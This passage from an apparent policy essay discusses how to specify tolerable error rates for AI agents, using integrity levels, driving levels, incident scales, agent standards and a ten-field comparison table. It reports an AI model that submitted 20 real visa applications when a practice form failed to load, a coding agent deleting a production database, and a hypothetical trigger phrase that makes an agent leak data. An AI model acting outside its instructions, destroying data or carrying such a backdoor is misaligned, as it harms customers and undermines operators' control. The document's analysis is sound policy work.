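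Safety integrity levels are a more successful precedent, and they give industries a common format. Each level stands for a range of dangerous failure rates for one protective function, stated per unit of exposure. Railways, process plants and machinery makers have adapted the scheme to their own equipment. Carmakers use a related scale from A to D, and assign a level based on how severe an injury would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. A railway and a chemical plant can both use integrity levels without tolerating the same number of accidents, because each works out the level it needs from its own limit on accidents.

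People still misuse the levels by applying them to a part instead of the whole function. Suppose a pressure sensor fails on four demands in 10,000, the controller on two and the valve on eight. Each part is within the range for SIL 3. But the tank has no protection if any one of them fails, so the function fails on about 14 demands in 10,000, which is only SIL 2. Buyers of agents could make the same mistake by assuming that a reliable model makes a reliable agent, whatever tools and data the company connects to it.

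The SAE driving levels, which run from 0 to 5, are probably the best-known scale for any autonomous system. They describe how a person and a system divide up the driving, and they caught on partly because journalists and lawmakers can refer to a level by a single digit. But that digit is easily mistaken for a safety rating. A Level 4 shuttle that crashes every 50,000 miles has a higher level than a Level 2 car that, with an attentive driver, crashes every million miles. The manufacturer also assigns the level according to how it intends people to use the system, so testing can't determine the level. When a law depends on the level, as California's disengagement rules did, a company could avoid the law by selling a system that needs supervision.

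Severity scales for incidents have a different weakness, which is that they can give very different incidents the same score. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the US government's method for cyber incidents, which scores each incident in eight categories, including its impact on information and how recoverable it is, and combines them into a weighted average from 0 to 100. If the weights were equal, an incident that scored 40 in every category would get 40 overall, as would one that scored 100 for information impact and recoverability but 20 for everything else. The average may be good enough for deciding which incident to deal with first, but it would be a poor basis for a limit, because most companies would tolerate far fewer incidents of the second kind.

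The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* avoids this by rating 13 kinds of harm separately, each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings, and according to the tracker, they agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other.

But the underlying database relies on voluntary reports, and rating their severity doesn't provide an error rate. Suppose it contains 20 serious incidents involving coding agents and two involving medical agents. If the coding agents did 100 million tasks and the medical agents 100,000, the medical agents had 100 times as many serious incidents per task. Pan and colleagues refuse to calculate rates from incident reports for this reason, and propose that registries also publish how many systems are in use and how many task-hours or tool calls they have completed.

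### What the new agent standards can express

None of the main efforts to standardize AI agents sets a maximum error rate, though several could supply part of one.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In October, NIST continued the identity work with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). This work gives organizations no way to state a tolerable error rate, but it might prevent some errors. For example, if PocketOS's hosting provider had tied permissions to each agent's identity, it might have refused to delete the company's data.

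Other efforts define which failures to count. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) instead defines an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. This definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company, and there is also a category for near-misses.

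*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. This was probably a control incident under the American definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's. The applications also seem to have had the same cause, so they could be counted as one incident or as 20. Nobody could calculate an error rate from either count without knowing how many practice forms the model filled out correctly.

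NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity score for future work but advise developers to set up severity scoring now. If each developer invents its own scale, one company may rate an incident "moderate" that another would rate "severe", and the agencies may find it harder to introduce a common score later.

Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI advises companies to limit what an agent can access and do, decide which actions need a person's approval, and make particular people accountable. A company that followed it would have to consider how severe an error could be and whether it could reverse the agent's actions, but would still choose its own acceptable error rate.

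Researchers have also proposed levels of autonomy for agents. In one scheme, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy increases. These levels help show whether an error rate applies before or after human review, since an approver can stop a mistake that an observer might only notice later. The scheme doesn't provide an error rate, and people could misread its levels as they misread SAE's. An agent with only an observer might be correcting typos in help pages, while one with an approver might be moving millions of dollars.

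The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to testing for errors. Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the consortium behind the standard, describes more than 50 safeguards in six domains, with quarterly outside testing and annual certification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests cover hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and unauthorized tool calls. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents in August, and that the certification comes with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the accounting body AICPA has since joined AIUC, the standard's publisher, in offering an assurance certification.

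A certificate shows that somebody tested the agent for hallucinations, but to compare the agent with a limit, a buyer would also need to know how many false answers the testers found per 1,000 questions. AIUC seems to accept that one pass mark wouldn't suit every use. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends that people independent of an agent's developers and operators challenge the thresholds for each high-risk deployment.

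In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026), which regulates America's national banks, tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. An agent's errors belong under existing headings such as credit or operational risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may fit its thresholds to each use, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. A bank can therefore state a tolerable error rate but doesn't have to. The approach makes sense for banks, which have long had categories and staff for measuring losses, but a software start-up that gives an agent access to its customers' databases may have neither.

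### Four limits on one form

The table puts four real limits into the same ten fields. The driving limit is the UN's general safety requirement for self-driving cars. The diagnosis limit is the one IDx-DR had to meet in its trial, and the prescribing limit is Utah's limit for Nolla Health's acne service. The coding limit is the one Replit's chief executive stated after an agent deleted a customer's database.

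| Field | Driving | Diagnosis | Prescribing | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | All driving for which the car has approval | Detecting diabetic eye disease in primary care | First prescriptions for non-severe acne | Changing a customer's software |
| Error counted | Blank | Missed case; false alarm | Disagreement with a doctor; missed "hard stop" | Deletion of a production database |
| Exposure unit | Blank | Patient with the disease; patient without it | Recommendation | Blank |
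| Severity class | Blank | Blank | Ordinary; serious | Serious |
| Maximum rate | Blank | 25% missed; 22.5% false alarms | 5% disagreements; no missed hard stops | Zero |
| Confidence | Blank | 95% | Blank | Blank |
| Human baseline | Competent and careful driver | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Means of recovery | Car can stop itself, but nothing undoes a death | Specialist corrects false alarms; next exam may catch missed cases | Doctors review cases; severe harm pauses the service | Backups |
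| Who bears the harm | Passengers and other road users | Patients | Patients | The customer and its own customers |
| Who accepted it | Manufacturer and approval authority | FDA | Utah's AI office and a state regulator | Replit's chief executive |

Twelve of the table's 40 cells are blank. Driving is the only column with a human baseline and the only one without a maximum rate. The UN's negotiators could agree on what a good driver is like but had no practical way to make a manufacturer prove a low crash rate before launch. The FDA could measure IDx-DR's error rate in a trial, but the limit it set doesn't show whether missing a quarter of cases would be better or worse than what doctors do.

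The baseline for prescribing is blank because the doctor's decision is treated as the correct answer. Utah could fill it in by having two doctors independently review the same acne cases. If the doctors disagreed on 8% of cases, a 5% limit on the agent's disagreements would be stricter than it looks, and perhaps impossible to meet reliably.

Leaving out the confidence level hardly matters for the coding agent, because Replit has to block the deletion altogether. It does matter for prescribing, where Utah has to judge its 5% limit from a sample of cases. If doctors disagreed with 4% of Nolla's recommendations, the state would need roughly 1,300 reviewed cases to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. Without a confidence level, readers could think a few dozen good results are enough to show "at least 95% agreement".

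The severity cell for diagnosis is blank because the trial had one limit for all missed cases, regardless of severity. The FDA could have added a stricter limit for disease that threatens sight, but the trial had too few such cases to test it well. The trial's result for those cases is consistent with a true detection rate from about 81% to 98%.

In every column, the people who bear the harm are different from the people who accepted the risk. Patients can decline to use an AI service and a software company can choose another supplier, but pedestrians can't opt out of the risk from self-driving cars. This is a good reason for a public authority to be involved in accepting that risk.

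Replit's limit also leaves out ordinary mistakes, but a company could use the same fields for those. For an agent that changes billing software, the company might allow fewer than one released change in 100 to charge a customer the wrong amount. It might require reviewers to check 300 changes without finding such an error, which would give it 95% confidence that the agent meets the limit. It could add that its own programmers make this mistake in one change in 80, that it refunds customers within a day and they bear the cost until then, and that its finance chief approved the limit. All of this fits into a short paragraph, and a customer could compare it with a rival's limit without knowing either company's technology.

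The ten fields are not quite enough. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim must also specify the system's operating conditions, and that its evidence may stop being valid when a prompt, model or tool changes. The billing company should therefore record which version it tested. If it switched to a new model, it would have to check another 300 changes or explain why the old results still applied.

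### Objections

Some harms shouldn't be measured on the same scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers both financial loss and child sexual exploitation, and any exchange rate between the two would be offensive as well as arbitrary. A shared form doesn't need one, because a company can state a separate limit for each kind of harm. The company still has to make trade-offs when it chooses between agents, for example if one leaks less customer data and the other gives fewer people wrong medical advice. Separate limits make that choice visible but no easier. They also work badly for harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. The tracker's ratings of individual incidents don't capture those harms either.

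A general-purpose agent has no fixed task to put in the first row. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such a system's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools people connect to it, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse it. This is a convincing objection to setting a single error rate for a model, but a much weaker one to setting a limit for a particular deployment, where the company knows which tools and data the agent can reach. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafts.

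Some errors can also be counted regardless of the task. The model that filed visa applications acted outside its instructions, and an agent that books flights or edits code could do the same. A company could therefore set one limit on unauthorized actions per 1,000 hours of agent work, alongside separate limits for errors in each task. It would still have to group those actions by severity, because opening the wrong file is much less serious than submitting a government form.

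Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose the situations in which an agent fails. Suppose an agent leaks customer data whenever a message contains a certain phrase, which appears in one ordinary message in a million. At 10,000 messages a day, it would leak data about once every 100 days. An attacker who discovered the phrase could cause a leak with every message, so the past rate would not predict future leaks.

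Existing definitions mostly leave out attacks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude them from their reliability metrics, and NIST, NSA and CISA don't count an action as a control incident if an attacker directed it. Separating attacks from other failures helps engineers find the cause, but a data leak harms customers just as much when an attacker is responsible. A company should therefore state a separate limit for attacks, such as the maximum share of skilled testers who succeed within 40 hours. Even after a good result, it would need to retest often because attackers learn new methods. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, intended to establish a common language, which would help companies specify which attacks they had tested.

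Companies can also game a published limit, as they could with disengagement figures. A company with a limit on "serious" errors could start classifying more of them as moderate. The best protection is to have someone else do the counting, or to count events that leave little room for judgment, such as refunds or restored backups. Neither is foolproof, and a company that counts refunds, for example, can lower the count by making them harder to get.

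A company that states in writing that it accepts one harmful prescription in 50,000 gives an injured patient evidence that it expected the harm. The document could also help the company by showing that it measured the risk and set a strict limit, but a cautious lawyer would probably still advise against writing it. If publication is voluntary, companies that publish nothing will therefore tend to have an advantage.

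Mandatory reporting would remove much of that advantage. As Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. That may change in the United States. Hoefer reports that after the visa applications came to light, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing the reporting process. If that process also required companies to report how much their agents were used, the government could calculate incident rates, and a company that reported honestly would no longer look worse than one that kept quiet.

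Finally, a shared scale can hide disagreement. In the early 2000s, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), regulators and investors treated everything with an AAA credit rating as similarly low-risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a complicated security built from slices of others. The differences went unnoticed for so long partly because the rating was convenient for almost everybody. A single grade for agents could hide differences in the same way. If an invoice agent and a prescribing agent both had an "A", a hospital might assume that somebody had tested them equally hard.

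This is a strong argument against reducing the ten fields to one grade, but it supports publishing the fields themselves. Someone who compared the AAA securities field by field would have seen that they rested on very different evidence. Filling in the form also helps show which disagreements are not about numbers. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's complaints about Doctronic, for example, would belong in the fields for the task and who accepted the risk, not the field for the maximum rate.
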